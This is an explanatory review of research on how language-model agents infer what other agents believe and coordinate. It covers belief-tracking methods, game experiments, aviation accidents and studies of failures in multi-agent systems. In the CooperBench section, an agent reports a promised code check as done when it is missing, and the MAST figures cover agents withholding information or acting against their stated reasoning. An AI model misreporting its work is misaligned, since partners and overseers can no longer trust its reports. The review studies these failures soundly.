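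Kim tested 28 models, 50 times with each of three descriptions of their opponents. Among the 21 models that reliably distinguished between opponents, the median guess was 20 against people and 0 against both other AI models and "AI models like you", though the average was slightly lower against the latter. Kim calls this pattern self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves as the most rational players. A simpler explanation is that they associate AI with the textbook answer.

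The experiment shows what models assume about AI opponents, but the assumption is partly wrong. A guess of 20 against people is sensible, since people's most common guesses are between about 22 and 33. But the 28 models in Kim's experiment didn't all choose 0 against AIs. Their typical guesses average roughly 9, so a player facing all of them would have done best with a guess of about 6. A model that expects perfect rationality from every AI would misjudge the several older models that guessed 22 or more.

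*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) compared models told they were playing "another AI agent" with models told they were playing themselves. Each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally between the two players, so a player gets back only 0.8 of each point they contribute. However, if a copy always contributes the same amount as the model, the model earns 16 points a round by contributing everything and 10 by contributing nothing.

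A model that reasoned this way should contribute more when it believes it is facing itself. In the first experiment, the four models contributed about 2 to 3 points more when they believed this, if the instructions were for both players to maximise their own payoff. If the instructions were for both to put the common good first, the same belief led them to contribute between 0.4 and 2.8 points less. The opponent was in fact always a different model.

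The effects were much smaller in a second experiment, which reworded the instructions and dropped the reminders of the opponent's identity. In a third, each model actually played against copies of itself, in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour the common good, now contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew it was playing copies of itself. The opponent's name evidently affects how models play, but whether they cooperate more or less depends on the instructions and the setup. An agent could not safely predict more cooperation from another just because both run on the same model.

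### Copies that collide

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well copies of a model coordinate when they have to match and when they have to differ. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some players only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another player's answer, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

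| Players | Any valid answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies matched far more often than people did, but much of that came from shared habits, since copies gave the same answer 58% of the time even when they had no reason to match. This is another reason to be cautious about tests such as EAST, in which both players are copies. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its copies less often when it tried to match them (79%) than when it simply answered (89%).

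When copies had to differ, the same habits worked against them. In their written reasoning, most models planned to avoid obvious answers and choose an obscure one, but a copy that follows the same strategy may choose the same obscure answer. Gemma 3 27B collided with its copies 93% of the time. A player can avoid most collisions by choosing at random, even if it knows nothing about its opponent. For example, two players who have to name different letters will collide only once in 26 games on average if either picks from the alphabet with equal probability. Models did improve when told to write a long list of answers and pick one at random.

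Ballestero and colleagues also told some models that the other player was an identical copy, and others that it was a person. This changed the models' written reasoning about the other player but had little average effect on outcomes. A model needs to take special care when trying to act differently from a copy of itself, and these models seem not to have taken enough.

Agents on a shared project often need to make different choices, for instance when several copies of an agent each pick a bug to fix from the same list. They can avoid picking the same bug if something distinguishes them, such as a number that tells each copy which part of the list to take.

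### Whether the target has beliefs to track

This modelling would be pointless if the target had no stable beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could explain its answers to many different questions. In one of three settings, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which the players try to discover who among them is secretly the werewolf. It then answered 16 separate questions about one player, including how likely that player was to be the werewolf, whether to vote against them, and whether to accept various bets. The other two settings were screening patients for kidney disease and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

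Consistent beliefs limit which combinations of answers make sense. Suppose a model believes that there is a 25% chance that the player is the werewolf. It should decline a bet that wins 2 points if this is true and loses 1 point if it isn't, because that bet loses a quarter of a point on average. It should accept a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, which gains a quarter of a point on average. In general, it should accept a bet that wins r points or loses 1 if its degree of belief is above

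1 / (r + 1).

The researchers estimated each model's degree of belief from some of its answers and used the estimate to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, and for weak ones much less often. Guessing would be right half the time. Weak models also answered bets differently from mathematically equivalent questions, while the strongest, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, were mostly consistent.

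In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This fits with the poor self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found. A model can give a probability for an outside fact without being able to predict how often it would break a rule.

Two copies of a model that read the same log can still reach different conclusions. In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about the same case several times, then gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If A runs a copy of B's model on everything B has read, A learns what B might believe, but it would need B's own reasoning to predict B's beliefs much more accurately.

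These results come from single decisions about questions with two possible answers. A working agent's beliefs change over many steps, and the experiment did not test whether one number would still predict its actions after a hundred steps.

### From one agent to a network

Baumann and Starnini simulated social networks of 1,000 agents to study what happens when many agents respond to one another. All the agents ran on a small Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Each agent saw a short political post, was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too. The researchers measured how far the post spread.

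To predict the spread, they first measured a single agent's response, f(m,k), which is the probability that it shares the post when m of the k accounts it follows have done so. An agent gets a new chance to share each time another account does. The probability that it has shared by the time m accounts have is therefore

F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k)).

For example, if an agent shares with probability 0.2 after the first account and 0.3 after the second, the probability that it has shared after both accounts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44.

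The agents' decisions to share a post depended on more than the proportion of accounts that had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. If it saw 20 of 100 do so, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Content mattered most for agents that followed few accounts. When one of three accounts had shared a post, an agent shared it with probability 0.82 if it was about the right to own a gun, but with probability 0.23 or less if it was any of the other three posts.

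Predictions based on f(m,k) closely matched the full simulations, but those based on a response averaged over agents with different numbers of accounts were often badly wrong. On networks in which a few agents have very many connections, their average error was 17 to 38 percentage points of the whole population. Most of these predictions overestimated the spread, but on one sparse network the prediction missed a large cascade of the gun post because the averaged response underestimated how readily agents with few connections would share it.

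*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) found a similar problem in groups of 17 agents that chose at each step whether to hold back, stay or advance. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the agents' responses in controlled situations, to use in place of the agents because it took less computation. When the group was described to the agents in one way, the model correctly predicted that they would stay if the situation was balanced. For situations that arose only when the agents interacted, it also predicted that they would stay, but they moved.

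Baumann and Starnini's agents had no memory, and each decision depended only on the post and two numbers, so a complete measurement was bound to predict them well. For agents with a long history, a developer would also have to measure how each agent's responses change with what it has read and done.

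## Adding an explicit model of the other agent, or having it report its state

A developer who can't rely on agent A to work out what agent B believes can add a component that models B, train A for the task, or have B report its own state. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the added components into prompts that tell a language model to think about others and explicit models that calculate what another agent probably has in mind.

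### Working back from an action

Bayesian theory of mind, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out in 2011, treats an action as evidence about the belief and goal behind it:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal).

The last term, the prior, is the probability of that belief and goal before the observer sees the action. The term before it is the probability that an agent with that belief and goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for every combination of belief and goal, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

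To take an example with invented numbers, suppose A has moved the configuration file from `config/` to `deploy/` and sent B a notice. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B has read it. A also thinks there is a 70% chance that B is about to change the timeout and a 30% chance that B is clearing out unused folders. Then A sees in the log that B has opened `config/`.

| B's belief and goal | Prior | Chance of opening `config/` | Product | Probability afterwards |
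|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old path, changing the timeout | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.126 | 41% |
| New path, changing the timeout | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 9% |
| Old path, clearing out folders | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 10% |
| New path, clearing out folders | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 39% |

The probability that B's belief is stale has risen from 20% to 51%. It would be 82% if A knew that B was changing the timeout. If A knew that B was clearing out folders, it would still be 20%, because B would then open `config/` whatever it believed. So A has to infer B's belief and goal together.

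The numbers in the third column are A's assumptions about how B behaves and don't come from Bayes' rule. If B sometimes returns to the old folder even with the notice in its context, the 0.05 might need to be 0.30, which would lower the probability of a stale belief from 51% to 35%. An observer that expects B to act sensibly on everything it has read will be overconfident.

The calculation may also not change what A should do. If a second configuration file does 20 times as much harm as a needless warning, A should send one whenever the chance that B will write to the old path is above 5%. That chance was already about 14% before B opened the folder.

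### Models that contain other models

In this example B isn't reasoning about A. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) covers the case in which B might be reasoning about A. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions for their long-run reward. A POMDP represents other agents only as noise.

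In an interactive POMDP, A instead assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and a model of B. The model can be a simple rule, or it can include B's own beliefs and preferences. After each move, A does the following:

1. It uses each candidate model to predict what B did.
2. It predicts how both agents' actions changed the world.
3. It predicts what B then observed and how B revised its beliefs.
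4. It gives more weight to the combinations that fit A's own observations.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which opening one door wins 10 points and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. Listening for the tiger's growl uses up 1 point and identifies the tiger's door with 85% accuracy. With one move left, an agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, so one growl is not enough, but two from the same side make it 97% sure. Whenever the other agent opens a door, though, the game puts the tiger behind a random one. If that happened between the two growls, the first is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and opening a door loses 6.5 points on average instead of gaining 6.7. A creak suggests that the other agent has opened a door. An agent that models the other can judge when its evidence is out of date, whereas one that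 treats the other as noise has to discount all its old evidence equally.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can neither observe nor directly change each other's models. One agent can influence another's beliefs only by changing something the other observes. This assumption fits protocols such as A2A, in which each agent is opaque to the others.

If A's model of B includes B's model of A, which includes A's model of B, and so on, the calculation never ends. The usual solution is to stop at a fixed level, where the innermost agent treats all others as noise. With up to M candidate models at each level and l levels, the work grows like solving Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. Ten candidates would mean solving about 10 POMDPs at one level and 1,000 at three, and even one can be impractical to solve exactly. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces this work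 by random sampling. An agent that stops at a fixed level may also mispredict one that reasons more deeply.

### A belief tracker outside the language model

SymbolicToM, which Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, drops the probabilities and records beliefs as graphs. One graph holds the true state of the world. Others hold what Bob believes, what Bob thinks Alice believes, and so on. Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob moves it to a box. The program handles the story as follows:

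1. It asks a language model what each sentence changes. For Bob's move, the answer is "The celery is in the box."
2. It adds this fact to the graph of the true state and finds the witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the celery in that graph.
3. It updates a belief graph only if every character in its chain is a witness. Bob's graph changes, but the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes does not.
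4. To answer where Bob thinks Alice will look, it selects that unchanged graph, gives a language model only the sentences the graph came from, and asks, "Where is the celery?"

The program removes what the character doesn't know, so the language model never has to ignore it. On ToMi, a large set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories, SymbolicToM raised GPT-3 Davinci's accuracy by 38 points to 92%. The researchers also wrote stories with new plots. The table includes a version of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned on ToMi, where it scored 98.5%.

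| Model | Two stories joined | Three active characters | Four containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 62% | 97% |
| GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 86% | 51% | 68% |
| Flan-T5-XL with SymbolicToM | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on ToMi | 51% | 68% | 32% |

The tracker helped nearly every model, though Flan-T5-XL lost ten points on the joined stories. Rewording the sentences caused more errors because the program made more mistakes building the graphs. Software logs record events in a fixed format, so a tracker for agents could avoid many of those mistakes.

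The rule for finding witnesses would need more work. SymbolicToM assumes that everyone in a place sees everything that happens there. The equivalent assumption for software would be that every agent with access to a folder knows what is in it. The number of graphs also grows quickly with the order of the beliefs. Five agents need 25 graphs for second-order beliefs and 125 for third-order ones.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried a simpler version in which the language model writes the tracker itself before answering. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, from 41.4% to 47.5%. Most of SymbolicToM's benefit may therefore come from having a program, rather than the model, decide who saw what, although the two studies used different tests and models.

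An accurate record of beliefs doesn't guarantee right answers either. Saxena and colleagues gave three models a correct table of a character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in five successive scenes, then asked questions, including some about how these had changed. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-oss-20B from 13.0% to 14.5%, about what guessing would give. The scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options, which probably put GPT-oss, a reasoning model, at a disadvantage. Llama gained much more on SimpleToM, where it had to make one inference rather than compare several states. A reminder about the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%.

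### Reasoning one step beyond the partner

More reasoning about a partner can make coordination worse. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built from Llama 3.3 70B that each reason at a fixed order. A zero-order agent ignores its partner's reasoning, a first-order agent assumes that its partner is zero-order, and a second-order agent assumes that its partner is first-order.

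In the simplest game, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds and score 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start from the same choice. Two zero-order agents both switch, so they still match. Two first-order agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay. Both pairs score 0 if the agents remember only the previous round. A zero-order agent paired with a first-order one scores the full 75, because one switches and the other stays. Agents coordinate when their orders are one apart, and fail to when their orders are equal or two apart. The pattern was similar in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Pairs one order apart delivered a soup in about 44 to 51 steps, while the others took 84 to 100, counting failures as 100.

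Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It uses three models of the partner, one for each order, to predict the partner's next action. It picks one of the predictions based on how accurate each model has been so far, responds to it, and updates the models' accuracy scores after the partner acts. In one version, called Hedge, a wrong prediction multiplies a model's weight by about 0.37. If only the first-order model is right in the first round, its weight rises from a third to 58% of the total. This is close to using Bayes' rule to infer the partner's order.

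The adaptive agent scored 70 to 75 points with every fixed partner. But a version that always followed the best predictor so far scored 0 with a copy of itself, because both copies adapted in the same way at the same time. Hedge picks predictors at random in proportion to their weights, which kept the copies from always making the same change and raised the score to between 64 and 68.

The fixed orders are artificial because an ordinary agent may reason more deeply about one problem than another. The effect also weakened when the researchers added a third option to the game and made the models' choices more random. Some pairs one order apart then did worse than some pairs of equal order. Mu and colleagues conclude that matching orders matters most when few joint choices succeed and both agents choose carefully.

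### Predicting a partner's reasoning without words

An agent that describes its partner in words tends to settle on one guess. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent to predict its partner's reasoning as lists of numbers, which may be able to represent several possibilities at once. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B play together. The partner writes out its reasoning, and the researchers save the model's activations at ten points in that text. The other copy, which sees only its own side of the game, learns to produce ten lists of numbers similar to those activations. In later games, it produces these lists without needing access to the partner's reasoning, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

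The table shows average scores on three Overcooked kitchens.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without additions | 94.7 |
| Prompted to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to write out its partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
| Adaptive order of reasoning | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Given the partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 |

Simply telling the agent to think about its partner lowered its score in one kitchen from 90.0 to 86.7. ToM2Vec improved the score in all three kitchens, and also with partners it hadn't trained with. When the partner was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, the average score rose from 167 to 185. Given six options for what its partner believed it was doing, the agent chose correctly 52.3% of the time, up from 41.7%.

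The gains elsewhere were smaller. In Hanabi, the score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%. Sivakumaran and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but by their own test, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. ToM2Vec adds about a second to each decision, which otherwise takes 11.5 seconds. It also needs training on examples from each game, and a developer can't read the lists of numbers to check what the agent expects its partner to do.

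### A module that helps some models and hurts others

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, March 2026) tests two additions at once. Three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, and each posts its observations and plans to a shared memory. With the first addition, each agent also writes down what it expects the others to do. With the second, it writes down its own beliefs, and a logic program checks them for contradictions. If the program finds a contradiction, the agent can revise its beliefs, with up to three attempts in total.

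GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without the two additions, predictions about the other agents and a belief check. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it had both. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the predictions and worse with the belief check as well. Weaker models often predicted the others' actions wrongly and coordinated badly as a result. The study used older models and no significance tests, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

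The agents were already telling one another their plans, so a prediction could add less. The belief check also misses stale beliefs, the most common problem in shared work. A stale belief need not contradict anything else an agent believes, so B's old file path would pass the check.

### Training on stories and on rewards

An agent could need fewer added components if training made its underlying model better at tracking beliefs. ExploreToM, introduced in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024), generates stories for such training. A program simulates characters who move objects, talk privately or publicly, and sometimes watch in secret or miss events because they are distracted. It records what everyone believes after each event, so it can calculate the right answers to questions about those beliefs. It also searches for sequences of events that a chosen model gets wrong,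 and a language model turns them into ordinary prose.

Stories in which characters have different beliefs are scarce in ordinary text. In at least 78% of the simple stories generated at random for the study, every character had the same relevant beliefs. Training worked best when every story contained some difference in belief.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 questions and tried it on five existing tests.

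| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (score from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The improvement was largest on ToMi and Hi-ToM, whose stories about people moving objects most resemble the training stories. There was no improvement on FANToM, where people leave and rejoin conversations. Sclar and colleagues suggest that FANToM's conversations, often over 1,000 tokens, were too long for a model trained on texts of up to 300 tokens. If so, the training may not help with agents' logs, which are much longer still. The GPT-3 model fine-tuned on ToMi is stronger evidence against transfer, since its score fell from 98.5% to between 32% and 68% when only the plots changed. ExploreToM's more varied stories seem to teach something more general, but all five tests ask questions about a text, so they don't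 show whether the trained model would choose better actions.

Mu and colleagues tested one Overcooked program trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for results instead of showing it correct answers. The program had no explicit model of its partner. It took an average of 49.1 steps across a range of partners, about the same as the two versions of their adaptive agent (48.1 and 49.2). Reinforcement learning can evidently produce good teamwork without an explicit partner model, at least in the game the program trained on. But this program was not a language model, and the comparison did not test it on another game.

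### Asking instead of inferring

B could also tell A what it believes and intends. As a rough measure of the benefit, an Overcooked agent that received its partner's actual next action and intention gained 23 points, almost twice as much as ToM2Vec gained by predicting them. Models also often did much better in Yin and colleagues' tests with supplied beliefs and in EnactToM's check with full information. But the information in all these experiments was correct and current, and reports between working agents are less dependable.

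| Type of report | What it makes known | How it becomes stale or false | Main cost | What A still has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | What the sender believed when it wrote the message | The facts change, or the sender was wrong | Space in every recipient's context | Whether B has read it and will act on it |
| Shared log | Which recorded events happened, and in what order | An agent acts without recording it, or reads an old copy | Reading a log that keeps growing | Who has read which entries, and why B acted |
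| Declared plan | B's goal and next steps | B meets an obstacle and changes course | Keeping the plan up to date | Whether B will follow it, and what B will do if it fails |
| Acknowledgement | That B received a message | B later loses the content through compaction | An extra message, and possibly a wait | Whether B understood and will remember |

The number of messages grows faster than the team. If each of five agents makes one change and messages each of the others about it, that takes 20 messages, and with ten agents it takes 90. A shared log needs only one entry per change, but agents have to read it at the right time. The log is more useful if each agent also records the last entry it has read. If A's move is entry 212 and B has read as far as 208, A knows that B hasn't yet learned of the move from the log, though B could have heard about it in a message.

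Declared plans can expose a mistake that B doesn't know it is making. If B declares that it will "change the timeout in `config/database.yaml`", A can see both the goal and the mistake. If B declares only that it will "change the timeout", A learns the goal. In the earlier example, that raises the probability of a stale belief from 51% to 82%, but A still can't be sure that B's belief is stale. Plans are therefore more useful when they name the files and facts they depend on. They can still be wrong even when B is sincere, because models are often poor at predicting their own behaviour.

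An acknowledgement is most useful if B writes it after reading the message and restates the content. An automatic receipt shows only that the software delivered the message, while a reply such as "I will use `deploy/database.yaml`" also shows that B understood which file had moved. However, B doesn't know whether A received the acknowledgement unless A acknowledges that too, and so on. If any message can get lost, no finite number of messages can make both agents certain that they share the same knowledge. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. In practice, agents have to stop at some point and accept a small risk.

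A can treat B's report as evidence and apply Bayes' rule to it. Suppose that after B opens `config/`, A asks for the file's location and B gives the new path. Suppose also that B would give this answer 98% of the time when it will use the new path, and 10% of the time when it will later go back to the old one because of its saved notes. The probability that B has a stale belief then falls from 51% to about 10%. The probability that B has a stale belief and is also about to change the timeout, and so will write to the old path, is about 8%. That is still above the 5% threshold for a warning, so A should ask B to correct its notes.

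## Whether this is enough when agents share control of a process

When two agents can send commands to the same database or power plant, one agent's misjudgement of what the other knows can do lasting damage, even if each command would have been reasonable by itself. If they were researching a report together, the same mistake would lose them some time. Before language models could act as agents, researchers worked out what people need in order to share control, and those requirements are a useful standard for agents too.

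### What joint work requires

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends an analysis of conversation to relay races, traffic and football coaching. It defines an activity as joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two authors who each write half a paper and then combine the halves are only working in parallel.

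Joint activity begins with a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to support the coordination, set aside some short-term goals for it, and tell the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues give the example of a driver following another home from a party because only the lead driver knows the way. If the two never explicitly agreed to coordinate, the follower may conclude after a few side streets that the leader is lost, and the leader may see the follower make one wrong turn and assume they no longer need help.

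The parties must then be able to predict one another, redirect one another when conditions change, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they know they share. Klein and colleagues stress that common ground is never perfect, so people have to keep testing and repairing it. They do this more carefully when the stakes are higher. For example, a nod is enough for friends who are chatting, but people negotiating a contract want better evidence that they have understood each other.

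A developer can write the compact into agents' instructions, but repair depends on an agent noticing that something has gone wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the communication failures in unsuccessful runs that lasted several rounds, and reports that the classification can help detect a failure while there may still be time to intervene. Because the study covers only unsuccessful runs, it cannot show how often agents repair a misunderstanding and go on to succeed.

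### Two controllers and one process

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* attributes many accidents to a mismatch between a process and its controller's model of that process. The controller, which can be a person or a program, bases its commands on this process model. Thomas (2018), in *STPA intro*, describes the model as the controller's beliefs about the current state of the process, the ways it can change, and how its variables should relate to one another. These beliefs can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or inaccurate.

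Leveson cites a principle of system theory that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". If agent A knows agent B only through a log, the log is A's measuring channel. Better reasoning lets A infer more from the log, but it can't recover an event that left no trace in it.

When two controllers share a process, their process models also have to agree with each other. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although such areas were a small share of the total. She also describes the crash of an Airbus A320 in Bangalore. One pilot had switched off his flight director, which gives steering guidance, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. The copilot did not, so when the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a different mode from the one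 the pilot expected.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. They had been flying on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, an automatic system that warns crews of nearby aircraft and, if a collision is close, issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

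| Seconds before the collision | Event | What the controller knew about the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend | It is flying level, which is true |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both crews descend | Nothing about the command or the descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev | Still nothing |
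| 20 | The radar screen can show the Boeing's descent for the first time | Still nothing, since he has turned to a third aircraft |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports the descent by radio | Still nothing, since other transmissions drown out the report |

The controller's belief about the Boeing was out of date. He did not know that TCAS had commanded its crew to descend, so he was unaware that it was descending.

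The controller could hardly have learned of the TCAS command through better inference, because TCAS had not yet issued it when he first told the Tupolev to descend. A few seconds later he might have guessed that TCAS would intervene, but he could not have known which crew it would tell to descend. The BFU considers it unlikely that, by the time the radar could show him this, he could have found an instruction that would safely prevent the collision.

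The Tupolev's crew was better placed to work out what the other crew had been told, because TCAS gives the two aircraft complementary commands. An order to climb implied that the other crew was probably receiving an order to descend. The crew did not infer this. A copilot with no assigned duties pointed out twice that the TCAS command was to climb, but the captain trusted the controller, who had just repeated the instruction. The crew's manuals were also ambiguous about whether TCAS or the controller took priority.

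The accident had other causes, including that one controller was working at two screens during the night shift. Another controller, in Karlsruhe, saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to call with a warning, but the phone lines were down for maintenance.

The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, and that aircraft automatically transmit TCAS commands to controllers. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted the first recommendation in November 2003. That rule makes crews predictable, and automatic transmission would give controllers the information they lacked, so neither requires anyone to get better at guessing what others know or will do.

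### How errors add up

A decision about a shared process usually depends on several facts about the other agent. In the household stories from Yin and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol was right about 94.7% of individual beliefs. If a decision depends on ten such facts and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.947¹⁰ ≈ 0.58.

A model would need to get 99.9% of individual facts right to have a 99% chance of getting all ten right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in that experiment at 99.4%, would get all ten right about 94% of the time.

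However, errors are often not independent. If A wrongly assumes that B has read a long message, A will be wrong about everything B could have learned from it. With an accuracy of 94.7% per fact, A could get all ten facts right as rarely as 47% of the time, if no two errors ever occur together, or as often as 94.7% of the time, if they always do. Clustering makes A more likely to get every fact right, but when A is wrong, it may be wrong about many facts at once.

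Clustering of errors across agents is more clearly harmful, because it weakens the checks that agents make on each other. Suppose two agents each answer a two-option question correctly 94.7% of the time, and they agree on an answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.3%. If the second agent repeats half of the first agent's errors, the chance is about 2.8%, so its agreement removes only about half of the 5.3% risk of relying on the first agent alone.

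Two copies of one model are likely to share errors because the same training gave them the same habits. If both tend to assume that a recipient reads a message as soon as it arrives, both will be wrong about a recipient that hasn't read it yet. A gap in a log that both have read will also mislead both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even different models often choose the same wrong answer, particularly when both are accurate. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

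These figures come mainly from multiple-choice tests, where models may tend to pick the same wrong option, so they may share fewer errors about what another agent believes. The vote also included weaker models, so comparing it with the best single model is somewhat unfair to voting. Still, A would do better to check the file system than to ask a copy of itself where B's file is.

### Failures in working systems

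Failures in systems built for practical tasks could show how often agents fail because they misjudge a partner. The best-known classification of these failures is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed with six expert annotators. The current version covers 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems, which failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. MAST sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: problems with the specification of the task or system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

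*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of failures, which matches MAST's own figures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) repeats an earlier breakdown that puts the share at about 37%. But much of this group has little to do with understanding a partner. The most common type in this group, at 13.2% of all failures, is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning. Withholding information accounts for 0.8% and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%.

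Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, found a clear failure to account for a partner's role, knowledge or intentions in 39 (16%) of 242 records with misalignment labels. Counting the 21 ambiguous records would raise the share to 25%. In one of the clear cases, a supervising agent worked with account passwords although the agent that operated Spotify needed an access token. They had already excluded another 258 records from mathematics tasks, in which the "partner" was a program that only ran code and had no beliefs to misjudge.

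These shares are rough. Ishfaq and Melo counted a case only if the record had enough evidence to show what the agent should have done instead, so they probably missed some real cases. Of the 39 they did count, 28 came from a single system, MetaGPT running on GPT-4o. An agent that acts against its own stated reasoning is also harder for its partners to model, because its statements are the best evidence they have.

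### Two programmers and one codebase

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that wrong expectations played a much larger role. They wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different but compatible features to the same code, which usually requires them to change overlapping parts of it. Each agent works on a separate copy and sees only its own assignment, but they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes and test both features.

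Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both features. The researchers also tested larger teams on 46 tasks, most of which pairs could solve. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of causing a failure, the rate for pairs would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The steeper fall suggests that coordination itself became harder, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

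Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicts between the two agents' changes but did not reliably raise the success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for those that didn't. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what those lines should do. One pair divided the lines correctly and still failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

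The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent announces where it will insert some code, and the other proceeds as if that code will not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at particular lines and later reports it as done, but it is missing |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no reply |

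The 42% represents 21 runs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, and deciding on a cause took judgement. The expectation category covers only cases in which an agent had clearly said what it was doing and its partner still behaved as if it weren't. The partner didn't need to infer anything but failed to use what it had been told, as models often did in SimpleToM, so more reports alone would not fix this.

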